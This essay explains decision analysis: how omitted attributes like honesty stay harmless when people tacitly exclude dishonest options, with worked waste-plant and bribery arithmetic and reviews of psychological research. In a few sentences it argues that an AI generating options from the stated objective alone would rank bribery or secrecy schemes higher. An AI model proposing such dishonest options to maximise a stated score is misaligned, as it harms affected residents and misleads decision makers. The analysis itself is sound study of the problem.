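# Unstated limits on the options people consider: why decision analysis depends on them, and what changes when AI generates the options

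## What does decision analysis leave unsaid about its options?

Decision analysis is a formal method for choosing among actions when more than one thing matters. The analyst lists the possible actions, scores each on a few objectives, weights the scores and recommends the action with the highest total. Governments have used it to compare sites for nuclear waste, and British local councils have used it to plan their budgets. According to Smith and von Winterfeldt's *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (2004), Ronald Howard of Stanford first used the name in 1966, and Howard Raiffa of Harvard published a practical introduction in 1968. They describe the field as mainly prescriptive, with practitioners who want to help people decide better and accept approximations and shortcuts to do so.

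Decision analysts have detailed procedures for comparing options but much looser ones for deciding which options to list. If the people who write the list leave off everything dishonest or cruel without saying so, the analysis can produce good advice without scoring honesty or cruelty. That may no longer be true when an AI writes the list.

### Three sites for a waste plant

Suppose a waste authority has to build an incinerator and needs planning permission from the local council. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Department for Communities and Local Government, 2009), for years the British government's main manual on such decisions, sets out eight steps the authority could follow.

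The authority begins by settling what the decision is for and who takes it. Then it lists its options, meaning the courses of action it could choose. Here there are three: an old quarry outside the town, a plot by the river and a field next to a motorway junction. The options it scores make up the menu. Next it picks attributes, which are measurable features that each stand for one objective (British officials usually call them criteria). It chooses the cost of building, the number of homes within earshot and the length of the average lorry trip. It measures each site on each attribute and converts the measurements into scores, with 0 for the worst site on the menu and 100 for the best.

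| Site | Cost | Homes within earshot | Lorry trip | Scores for cost, noise, haulage | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry | £48m | 40 | 18 km | 0, 100, 0 | 40 |
| Riverside | £40m | 340 | 6 km | 100, 0, 100 | 60 |
| Junction | £44m | 115 | 9 km | 50, 75, 75 | 65 |

The last column depends on the weights. Asking "how important is noise?" is the wrong way to find them. The right question is how much the change from worst to best on this particular menu matters, and analysts call the answer a swing weight. Say the authority cares equally about bringing the cost down from £48 million to £40 million and about bringing the number of homes within earshot down from 340 to 40, and cares half as much about cutting the lorry trip from 18 kilometres to 6. The weights are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis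 (MCDA)* (2024), which comes from the network of analysts in the British civil service, gives the standard formula for the total:

V = (v1 × w1) + (v2 × w2) + (v3 × w3) + …

Each v is a score and each w a weight. For the junction site this gives 20 + 30 + 15 = 65, the highest total of the three.

An analyst can validly add an option's weighted scores only if they can score it on each attribute without knowing its scores on the others. The manual gives a trifle as a counterexample. How much someone enjoys it depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so a weighted sum of the amounts won't reliably rank trifles correctly.

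Finally, the authority tests how much the result depends on the numbers. It depends on them quite a lot, since with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 the riverside plot would win by 70 points to 62.5. A careful analyst would tell the authority this and might suggest looking for a fourth site.

### The options nobody listed

The stated objective is the total that the model computes from its attributes. It leaves out some of what the authority cares about, such as the smell on a warm day and whether the residents will ever trust the authority again. A feature that matters to the decision maker but is not in the model is an omitted attribute.

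Honesty is another unstated limit. Nobody at the authority suggested bribing the council, or building the plant without telling the residents, and no attribute records whether a scheme is honest. Leaving out that attribute does no harm while the dishonest options are left out too, but it matters once somebody adds them. Suppose that building at the junction without telling the residents saves £4 million in hearings, delays and concessions, cutting the cost to £40 million. Bribing the council to skip the hearings saves the same amount, less £1 million for the bribe. Noise and haulage don't change. The secret scheme then scores 85 and the bribe 80, while the honest junction scheme still scores 65 and drops to third place.

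On this scale £4 million is worth 20 points, so the recommendation is a mistake for any authority that would give up more than £4 million to deal openly with its residents. A fourth column, for open dealing, would correct it. But that column would not have changed the ranking of the original three schemes, because all three were open and it would have added the same number to every total.

Let S(a) be the stated objective for option a, and let O(a) be the weighted sum of the omitted attributes, assuming these add up in the same way. The authority's full value for the option is S(a) + O(a). If two options have the same O, they differ in value only by the difference in S, so the analyst can ignore O however much it matters. Swing weighting gives the same result. If the best and worst sites under consideration are equally honest, the swing for honesty is zero and so is its weight, even for people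 who care about honesty more than anything else in the table.

A tacit constraint kept the two extra rows off the menu. Such a constraint is a limit on acceptable options that people observe without having stated it. A statute does forbid bribery, but the limit was still tacit in this analysis because nobody wrote it down there or looked up the statute before leaving out the bribe.

The manual also contains a more everyday example. Fred Jones needs a new toaster, and his family scores seven models on price, evenness of toasting, a reheat setting, a warming rack, slot width and general drawbacks. Stealing a toaster would have beaten all seven on price, but the family does not consider it, and there was no need for the manual to say so. A different omission does cause Fred trouble. On his first attempt he thinks only about even toasting and burnt fingers and buys a Philips, which he returns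 after his wife mentions that her friend's toaster has a rack for warming rolls. Leaving out warming racks mattered because they differ from one toaster to the next, whereas leaving out theft made no difference because he would have paid for every toaster he considered.

### Where the menu comes from

Official guidance on drawing up the list of options is brief. The Department for Communities and Local Government notes that ideas have often already been proposed, sometimes many years earlier, and suggests checking them informally against legal and similar restrictions to avoid gathering data on clearly infeasible ones. Most of its other advice on options concerns lists that are too short. Groups think of fewer options when they feel threatened, and analysts often examine a single proposal as though there were no alternative, so the department urges teams to keep adding and modifying options.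 It describes a workshop at the computer firm ICL where managers wanted to cancel a project and its developers wanted to finish it. After a night's reflection, the participants arrived at a joint venture and a partial sale, which cut ICL's costs and increased its benefits. Such advice is safe as long as the people adding options keep to the limits that shaped the original list.

The menu of options also shapes the criteria used to judge them. When the options are already given, the department recommends finding criteria by asking how the options differ in ways that matter. If a team is comparing three honest schemes, that question will not bring up honesty. The department even allows a team to delete a criterion on which all the options seem likely to perform alike, since the ranking would not change. But it advises caution, because nobody has formally scored the options on that criterion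 yet, and later options may differ on it, especially where delegated groups use the same decision model or apply it to a series of problems. The department had ordinary project appraisal in mind, but its warning also covers much of the worry about options generated by AI.

Some filters are explicit, so we can see how they affect an attribute. Nirex, the body that was to build an underground store for Britain's radioactive waste, had cut more than 500 possible sites to twelve by the middle of 1988, and safety was a major ground for rejection. When specialists then weighted the criteria for the remaining sites, they gave costs 100 and safety 10. The manual explains that they thought the difference in cost between these sites mattered ten times as much as the difference in safety, because all the sites had already passed as potentially safe, and not that money was ten times as important as safety.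 (The inspector at a later public inquiry still thought safety should have had more weight.) Applying those weights to the original sites would have given safety far too little weight. A tacit constraint would also make the remaining options differ less on an attribute, but there would be no record of the options it had removed.

The British government has since replaced the 2009 manual with the 2024 update of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2013). For public spending, officials may now use multi-criteria decision analysis only to narrow a long list of options. They assess the shortlist with cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

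Decision theorists noticed long ago that a formal decision requires a restricted frame. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms underlie much of the field, confined them to what he called small worlds. According to the economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the axioms where the decision maker cannot work through every contingency in advance. Savage was worried about unforeseen information rather than scruples, but his small worlds also require somebody to fix the available actions before the calculation starts.

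### The argument in six steps

The waste plant example includes every step of a more general argument, which no single author appears to have set out in full. Decision analysts explained what happens when a model is incomplete, and psychologists studied how people narrow their options. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning problems, began using computers to generate options early on. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have studied what goes wrong when a system pursues an incomplete objective. Some steps in the argument are mathematical, and others are factual claims that need evidence.

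1. **Models omit attributes that matter.** This is a claim of fact, and practitioners make it about their own work. Smith and von Winterfeldt write that a useful model may lack sources of value that a fully rational firm would consider. The Government Analysis Function tells officials that the method "rarely captures all the nuances associated with a decision". Some of the omission is deliberate, because a model with too many criteria is laborious to fill in and hard to explain. Most analyses in the 2009 manual's experience use between six and twenty.

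2. **People rule out options that do badly on many of these attributes before any scoring starts.** This too is a claim of fact, about psychology. It says more than that menus are short, which is fairly easy to accept: Koralus and Alfano (2016), in *Reasons-based moral judgment and the erotetic theory*, argue that adults typically choose among the few alternatives a question puts in front of them and not among all the options they know of. The claim here is that the missing options are disproportionately the ones that break norms.

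3. **So the omitted attributes vary little across the menu.** Part of this is mathematics. Striking options off a list can never widen the range of an attribute across that list, and striking off everything below some level removes the low end. How narrow a range is left is a question of fact, and the answer will differ from one attribute to another. The range may be very narrow for honesty. It may be as wide as ever for the smell of the plant, if no norm makes anyone drop a smelly site before the scoring.

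4. **So leaving them out costs little.** Given a narrow range, this is mathematics: someone who picks the option with the highest S can lose at most the gap between the highest and the lowest O on the menu. Decision analysts have a related finding, the flat maximum, according to which moderate errors in the weights cost little near the optimum.

5. **A machine that generates options from the stated objective alone need not leave out the same ones.** As worded, this is close to a point of logic. If a search procedure receives S and no information about O, it has no basis for preferring the honest one of two schemes with equal S, and it will rank a dishonest scheme higher whenever dishonesty saves money. Whether a given machine really works from S alone is a question of fact. A system that learned from a great deal of human writing may have picked up many human limits along the way. The order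 of work can favour the problem even without a machine. The Government Analysis Function notes that analysts sometimes fix the whole model, weights included, before they look at any options, as when a public body publishes a scheme for scoring tenders. Whoever set those weights could not check them against the options that later arrived.

6. **So the omission can become costly.** That it can is a matter of arithmetic, and the two extra rows in the waste case are enough to establish it. With them on the menu, the most the authority can lose through the missing column is no longer zero. It is the full value that the authority places on open and honest dealing, less whatever the dishonest scheme saves. How often real machines propose such rows, and how bad the rows are, are questions of fact.

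## Why can a decision analysis with missing objectives still give good advice?

The waste authority's table had rough weights and no column for open dealing, but it gave good advice as long as the two dishonest schemes were not among the options. Decision analysts have a well-tested reason not to worry much about rough weights, but that reason doesn't cover missing columns. When a missing column is harmless, the reason has to do with which options are being compared.

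### Why rough weights cost little

Some of the clearest numbers come from experiments on perception. In the 1950s psychologists began paying volunteers for correct answers, assuming that people who wanted the money would respond in whatever way earned the most. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) calculated how much a volunteer would lose by responding in some other way.

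In one of their cases a volunteer looks at two objects and says which is brighter. A right answer earns one cent and a wrong answer earns nothing. After each look the volunteer has some probability in mind that the first object is the brighter one, and the best rule is to answer "first" whenever that probability is above one half. Now suppose the volunteer uses a different cutoff, p, and that every probability between 0 and 1 comes up equally often. With these payoffs, their formula for the average earnings per trial, in cents, reduces to

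EV(p) = ½ + p − p²

The best cutoff, one half, earns 0.75 cents. A cutoff of one quarter or three quarters is off by a quarter of the scale, yet it earns 0.6875 cents, only about 8% less. The loss in cents is the square of the error, so small errors lose almost nothing and doubling an error quadruples the loss. Even a volunteer who picked a new cutoff at random on every trial would lose less than 12%.

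This is called the flat maximum because the curve of earnings against the cutoff is nearly level around its top. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards found much the same in a task where people listen for a faint tone in noise. A listener whose criterion was off by one standard deviation would lose only about 10% or less. They remarked that researchers had rediscovered flat maxima, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". The result made much of the careful measurement in their field, decision theory, look unimportant, but they thought it might also explain how the world keeps working when people decide so badly.

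Their reassurance has limits, some of which they stated. A loss of 1% on a very large decision is still a lot of money. Their general argument also assumes that the list contains no dominated acts. An act is dominated if some alternative does at least as well whatever happens and sometimes does better. They also excluded the "diabolical" volunteer, who works out the best cutoff and then always gives the opposite answer.

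*The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) applied the finding to choosing a model. If several models predict about equally well, users can choose whichever is cheapest to build and easiest to use. Its examples were credit scoring and predicting sudden infant death.

### Equal weights and random weights

A version of this result also holds for the weighted sums used in decision analysis. The psychologist Dawes (1979) made it famous in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He called a weighted sum "proper" if a statistician chose its weights to predict some outcome as well as possible, and "improper" if the weights came from anywhere else, such as intuition or a random number generator.

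One of Dawes's cases concerned 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. He wanted to predict how the faculty would later rate them, using an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, though he could use only 23 of the students for that comparison. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.) A prediction that gave the three measures equal weight had a correlation of 0.48.

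Dawes examined this case alongside four others. For each one, he and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also built 10,000 models with random weights. They fixed only the sign of each weight, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour.

| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
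| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On average, the random weights did at least as well as the judges in all five cases. Dawes had already reported this result in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). The last column somewhat overstates how well fitted weights predict, because those weights were tested on the same cases they were fitted to. When weights were fitted on some cases and tested on others, equal weights did better than the fitted ones in three of the four comparisons Dawes gives.

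The reason is partly algebra. If two attributes, X and Y, vary equally and are uncorrelated, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Someone who uses the second formula when they should use the first has the weights backwards, but both totals rise when either attribute rises, so options that score well on one usually score well on the other.

Dawes gave people full credit for choosing the attributes. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the features they had coded did. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". The evidence for rough weights depends on people already knowing which variables to look at.

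### Leaving out an attribute is a worse mistake

Each of Dawes's comparisons keeps the list of attributes fixed and changes only the weights. An omitted attribute has a weight of zero, which is a much bigger error than a weight that is too high or too low by half. In his two-attribute example, if the right total is X + 2Y and the model uses X alone, the correlation with that total falls from 0.80 to 0.45.

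How bad it gets depends on whether X and Y go together across the options. The same algebra gives these correlations with the right total:

| Correlation between X and Y | Weights backwards (2X + Y) | Y left out (X alone) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

If options that are good on X tend to be good on Y, then scores on X partly reflect Y even when nobody has measured Y. If they tend to be bad on Y, the stated total can be worthless as a guide. Dawes warned that even the result about rough weights holds generally only where the attributes do not correlate negatively. This condition is hard to meet in decision analysis, because once an analyst has thrown out the options that are worse on everything, those that remain are often good on one attribute and worse on another, like the cheap but noisy plot by the river.

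Dawes's best-known model predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love (retold in Harford, 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*). Among 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often. The model leaves out money, children and illness, but a couple with money trouble probably argues more, so the score still reflects some of what is missing.

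The other example is a choice of ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected that these caused worse wounds. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve and got three attributes: stopping an armed person from firing back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal and found a bullet that stopped people better and injured them less than the one the police were using. The experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so leaving out bystanders would have done little more than change the weights. Leaving out both injury and bystanders would have meant judging the bullets only on stopping power,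 which depends on the width of the entry wound.

### The most that an omission can cost

Correlations describe how well a model performs on average across many options. The guarantee mentioned earlier applies to a single decision, holds whatever the correlation is, and can be proved in two lines.

Let M be an option's score on the stated objective and Z its score on one omitted attribute, and let w be how much a unit of Z is worth in units of M. The true value of the option is

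V = M + wZ

(In the notation of the waste plant example, M is S and wZ is O.) Let a be the option with the highest M, which is the one the analysis recommends, and let b be the option that is really best. Choosing a loses

V(b) − V(a) = [M(b) − M(a)] + w[Z(b) − Z(a)]
≤ w × (highest Z on the menu − lowest Z on the menu)

The second line follows because a has the highest M, so the first bracket is zero or negative. The loss is therefore at most w times the range of Z across the menu.

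Suppose the authority now looks at three new sites, scored from 0 to 1. Z is how openly each scheme deals with the residents, and w is 0.5, so a full unit of openness is worth half a unit of everything in the model, which is a lot.

| Site | M (stated) | Z (omitted) | V = M + 0.5Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.150 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.135 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.060 |

Openness runs from 0.90 to 0.95, so the loss from ignoring it is at most 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Here the loss is zero, since site A is best whether or not openness is counted. The authority could have known this without scoring each site on openness, because site A leads site B by 0.04 on the stated objective and openness can shift the comparison by at most 0.025. In general, the loss is at most w times the range of Z, minus the leader's lead on M, or zero if that is negative.

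The omission does a little harm when the sites' scores are closer together. If site B had scored 0.69 on the stated objective, its true value would have been 1.165, and the authority would have lost 0.015 by choosing A.

The guarantee held because the three sites were about equally open, even though the analysis gave openness a weight of 0 instead of 0.5. The guarantee did not depend on the flat maximum.

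### Weights that belong to one menu

Swing weights build the same reasoning into the way analysts set up a model. Take the range of Z on the menu, call it R, and rescale Z so that the least open site scores 0 and the most open scores 1. Writing z for the rescaled score,

wZ = w × (lowest Z) + wR × z

The first term is the same for every site, so it cannot affect the ranking. The remaining weight on the rescaled attribute, wR, is its swing weight before the analyst scales all the weights to add up to one. It is also the limit on the loss from the previous calculation, so the loss from leaving out an attribute is at most its swing weight.

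For openness, wR is 0.025, which is too small to change the advice, so an analyst can rightly drop the column. A client who says that openness matters enormously isn't necessarily disagreeing, because the client means w and the analyst means wR.

But R depends on the set of options, so the weights go out of date when that set changes. Dawes's example of two graduate school applicants shows how easily this happens. The first has an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the second has 680 and 3.7. Dawes says viable applicants range from 500 to 800 on the exam and from 3.0 to 4.0 in grades. Rescaling both measures to those ranges and weighting them equally gives the first applicant 1.13 and the second 1.30, so the second wins.

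Suppose the committee now also considers people with grade averages as low as 2.0, rescales the grades to the new range, and keeps the weights equal. The first applicant wins by 1.48 to 1.45, even though neither applicant has changed and nobody on the committee has changed their mind about grades. The committee should have doubled the weight on grades because their range is now twice as large. With that correction, the second applicant wins again by the same margin as before.

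A careful analyst will make that correction for every column in the model. Nobody will make it for a column that is not there, because doubling a weight of zero leaves zero. Suppose someone proposes a fourth site, D, that scores 0.75 on the stated objective and 0.20 on openness. The analysis recommends D. Its true value is 0.85, so the authority loses 0.30 compared with site A, twelve times what had been the largest possible loss. Dropping openness was correct for the first three sites, but one new row has raised its swing weight from 0.025 to 0.375. (How fast such rows turn up as a search gets larger is a separate calculation.)

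Real models also lack more than one attribute. The limit on the loss is then the range of the weighted sum of all the missing attributes. High scores on one may offset low scores on another, but in the worst case the separate swings add up, so the number of omissions matters even when each is small. Seven omitted attributes with a swing of 0.025 each could produce a loss of up to 0.175, which is more than four times site A's lead.

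### How much people leave out

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) report that people overlook quite a lot of their own objectives. They asked participants to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. Participants then ticked the relevant items on a master list of possible objectives and marked which of those matched something they had already written. The ticked items without a match were objectives that the person recognised as relevant but had not thought of.

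In the first study, the researchers asked full-time MBA students about choosing a business school, which all of them had recently done. They repeated the study with executives on a weekend MBA course, and waited a week before asking them to rank their objectives, so that they would be less likely to favour the ones they remembered writing. For the third study, the researchers recruited students who were looking for a summer internship. They gave these students a week to think, reminded them halfway through, and encouraged them to ask other people.

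| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives they thought of themselves | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives they recognised only on the list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | no ranking |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | no ranking |

So people missed about half of the objectives they later called relevant, and a week of thinking did not noticeably help. The missed objectives also mattered to them. In the third study, where students rated each objective from 1 to 9, the missed ones averaged 6.8, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of.

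Keeney saw something similar at Seagate, a maker of disk drives. In 1995 he began helping the company set objectives for a software business it had put together from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers, shareholders and society, and sent them written lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

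Bond and colleagues had some evidence against the concern that people tick more objectives than they care about because ticking a box is easy. In the third study, they added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and its average rating was only 2.9. They also thought the matching had been generous. For example, one student claimed that "provides an enjoyable environment" covered making good networking contacts.

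A better reason for caution is that the items on the master lists overlap. The internship list includes both "enhances my resume" and making the student more attractive for full-time jobs. It also includes both the pride of landing a prestigious internship and working at a respected company. A student who wrote down one of a pair and forgot the other has left out an attribute that is probably positively correlated with one in the model. By the arithmetic above, that omission probably does much less damage. Bond and colleagues said they had no direct evidence that the omissions made anyone's decision worse.

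The researchers drew up their list of 29 internship objectives partly from the students' own answers, yet none of the objectives is about whether the work is legal or whether the student will have to deceive anyone. The students probably cared about both but didn't mention them because none of the internships they were considering raised the question. At Seagate, only one of the twelve executives named an objective concerning society, which was to be a good corporate citizen, although society was among the categories that Keeney's method covered. Some of the others may not have cared, and some may have taken it for granted, but it is hard to tell which from an interview about objectives.

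### What the omissions cost

Measuring the harm takes a different kind of study, in which the researcher knows the full value of every option and can check an incomplete model's recommendations against it. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* cites a 1980s paper by F. H. Barron on how missing attributes influence the choice of a best option. *Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (1996) simulated missing attributes together with errors in decision makers' answers about their preferences. The procedure for eliciting those answers affected how well the resulting models predicted preferences. The harm from omitting an attribute may therefore depend partly on how the analyst asks about the others.

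The most direct evidence comes from Kusumastuti and John (2024), in *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*. They compared real decision analyses from fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management with versions that kept only some of the objectives. They checked whether the two versions ranked the same option first, how much value was lost by following the smaller model, and how closely the rankings agreed. The harm from leaving out objectives was "highly variable". It depended mainly on the correlations between the attributes, how competitive and spread out the options were, and how unequal the weights were.

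The original waste plant table is small enough to test the same way by hand. In the full model, the junction scored 65 points and the riverside plot scored 60.

| Column removed | Site with the highest remaining total | Loss on the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Junction | 0 |
| Noise | Riverside | 5 points |
| Haulage | Junction | 0 |

The correlations explain most of this. Cost and haulage scores are closely correlated across the three sites (0.96), so either one can substitute for the other. Noise scores tend to fall as cost scores rise (−0.96). Without the noise column, nothing in the model represents the interests of the people living near the river.

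Noise has a swing weight of 40 points, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 40, but the actual loss is small because the riverside plot is the second-best site, only 5 points behind the best. An incomplete model can easily pick the wrong option when the leading options are close in true value, but little is lost when it does. Larger gaps between the options make a wrong choice worse, but the missing objectives must also carry more weight to cause one.

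When weights are steep, the possible loss depends heavily on which objective is missing. Suppose that one attribute has a weight of 0.8 and two others have 0.1 each. Leaving out one of the minor attributes can lose at most 10 points on the same scale, while leaving out the major one can lose up to 80. People who forget only minor objectives would therefore be fairly safe, but in the second study by Bond and colleagues, 35% of the participants forgot their most important objective.

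Kusumastuti and John's results don't support a general claim that omitting objectives is harmless, but they leave room for a narrower one. The objectives they removed had all been included in existing models. Analysts tend to include an attribute because the options differ on it, so removing one is a severe test. Anything the original analysts had also left out, such as whether an energy project involved bribery, was missing from both versions, so comparing them could not measure the loss from omitting it. The guarantee still applies to such attributes, and how much protection it gives depends on how similar the options were before anyone scored them.

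## How do people rule out options before weighing them, and does that hold omitted attributes steady?

The waste authority can omit open dealing from its table with little harm as long as all its schemes are about equally open. The argument is that they will be, because people discard norm-breaking schemes, or never think of them, before scoring starts. Psychologists have good evidence that people rule out options this way, but much less evidence about how alike the remaining options are.

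### Acts that seem impossible at first

Josh is on his way to catch a flight when his car breaks down. Phillips (2017) uses this story to explain experiments he ran with Fiery Cushman. Participants read about people with problems like Josh's and judged whether various solutions were possible or impossible. The 144 proposed solutions included ordinary acts, like hailing a taxi, and physically impossible ones, like teleporting to the airport. Others were improbable (fixing the car by banging on it), irrational (selling the car in return for a ride) or immoral (sneaking onto public transport).

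Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, concluded from three studies that adults often treat immoral and irrational events as impossible by default. In one study, half of the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while the others had to wait that long before answering and could then take their time.

Participants with time to think called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, while those in a hurry called as many as half impossible, according to Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017). Phillips gives a lower figure for the hurried group, almost 40%, in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, but it covers immoral and irrational acts together, and the effect was weaker for irrational ones. Time pressure made no real difference to judgments of ordinary acts, so the hurried group wasn't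 simply answering at random.

Even in a hurry, people called at least half of the immoral acts possible. The experiment didn't measure which options people leave out when they make their own list, because participants judged acts that somebody else had written down. If people left dishonest schemes off their own lists only as often as they called these acts impossible, plenty of schemes would still reach the scoring stage. But the real rate of exclusion could be much higher, since a person may agree that Josh could sneak onto a bus and still never think of it when their own car breaks down.

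It is also unclear what people mean by "impossible" when they have a second and a half to answer. Children often deny that improbable events can happen. Yet *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* cites evidence that children aged six to eight have no trouble picturing such events but do have trouble picturing truly impossible ones. A hurried adult might likewise say "impossible" and mean only "you can't do that". Phillips and Cushman partly answer this. They studied how people judge whether someone was forced to act as they did, which depends on what else the person could have done. These judgements followed the hurried answers about possibility and not the reflective ones, so the hurried answers seem to reflect something people use in their reasoning.

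Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the main effect. FORRT's *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt. Watkins and Brandt also found that the effect varied with how immoral the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. Decision analysis usually involves mild temptations, such as an official running a slightly misleading consultation. If the effect is weaker for smaller wrongs, the official may see that option as an ordinary possibility.

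The researchers also tried stories set in wartime, because soldiers may kill combatants but not civilians. The setting did not change people's answers as the researchers had expected, so it is unclear how well first reactions adapt to the rules of a particular setting.

### What comes to mind

*How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) offers a more general theory. The researchers reviewed work across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They thought the main purpose of this bias was to help with decisions, because nobody has time to think through every possible action. If they are right, people who have to generate their own options should mostly come up with likely and good ones.

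In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) tested this by asking 100 people for the first number that came to mind for 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Each person answered for 20 of them. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the typical first number fell between the average and the ideal, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

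In a second experiment, 400 people learned about an invented hobby called flubbing. They saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed that week, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants learned that long sessions were healthy and others that they were harmful. Then, without warning, the researchers asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers averaged 60 minutes when long sessions were healthy and 34 when they were harmful, although both groups had seen the same amounts. Participants' estimates of the average amount differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes.

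The formula that best fitted these answers multiplies two things:

chance that an amount comes to mind = how common it is × how good it is + a small constant

Bear and colleagues also tried adding commonness and goodness instead of multiplying them, which would let a common amount come to mind readily even if it was unhealthy, but this fitted less well. In the multiplied version, the worst amounts had a goodness of only about 0.05, compared with 1 for the best, so even common amounts rarely came to mind if they were bad. The constant still leaves every amount some chance. The second step of the argument depends on this pattern, but the evidence here concerns minutes spent on a hobby, not courses of action. In *Children use positive prescriptive information when asked to predict random samples*, Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz report that what is good influences children's predictions even of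 a random draw.

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues studied actual decisions in nine experiments with 3,972 people. They proposed that people store a rough estimate of how well each action has turned out in the past. On their account, these estimates bring a few actions to mind, and people then work out which one suits the present situation.

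A simulation shows why this would be a sensible way to think. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, evaluating one takes 1 unit of time, carrying one out takes 25 units, and there are 1,025 units in total. Someone who evaluates every action has time to act only once, while someone who acts on habit alone can act 41 times but often does the wrong thing. Unless past value predicted present value perfectly, the best results came from evaluating only the 2 to 12 actions with the best records. In the experiments, people typically reported considering 2 to 4 options.

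In one experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Then they listed every food that had come to mind and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they generally liked it and on how well it suited the dentist's restrictions.

| Foods and rating | Above the midpoint | Below the midpoint |
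|---|---|---|
| Foods that came to mind, general liking | 66% | 13% |
| Foods that came to mind, suitability that night | 49% | 33% |
| Foods chosen, suitability that night | 85% | 3% |

This is close to decision analysis with an omitted attribute. The restrictions are like the stated objective, and general liking is like the omitted attribute. Participants chose mainly on the restrictions, yet they liked the chosen foods about as well as the others on their lists. They could safely ignore liking when they chose because it had already influenced which foods they thought of.

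Morris and colleagues did not test whether norms influence stored values in the same way. It seems plausible that they do, since most people who have been caught lying will remember it as having gone badly. But someone who has repeatedly profited from lying may have stored a high value for it, and dishonest options would then come to mind more easily.

People may also find this habit hard to suppress. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues asked some participants which meal they would most want cooked for them, and others which they would least want. Participants looking for a meal they disliked were more than six times as likely to report thinking of one they liked as participants looking for a liked meal were to report thinking of one they disliked. If norms work similarly, a planning team asked to "think of everything" may still think of few shameful schemes.

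### Passing over an option that is in plain view

People can also rule out an option after thinking of it. *Does Deciding Among Morally Relevant Options Feel Like Making a Choice?* (Kouchaki, Smith and Savani, 2018) opens with Muhammed Chohan, who saw a thief smash a car window, slap the driver and run off with her bag. Chohan chased the thief and recovered some of the driver's things. He could have stayed in his own car, but he told an interviewer that he "had no choice but to help".

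Kouchaki and colleagues looked for the same feeling in eight studies with 2,217 people. In the first, 200 Americans imagined deciding whether to advise a friend to do each of four things: have an abortion, smoke marijuana, vote for a local ban on firearms, and recycle some junk mail. They rated how much they saw each issue as a moral one, from 1 to 5, and then how much they felt they had had a choice, on a seven-point scale. For each extra point on the moral scale, sense of choice was 0.34 points lower on average, so people who saw an issue as entirely moral scored about 1.4 points lower than those who did not see it as moral at all.

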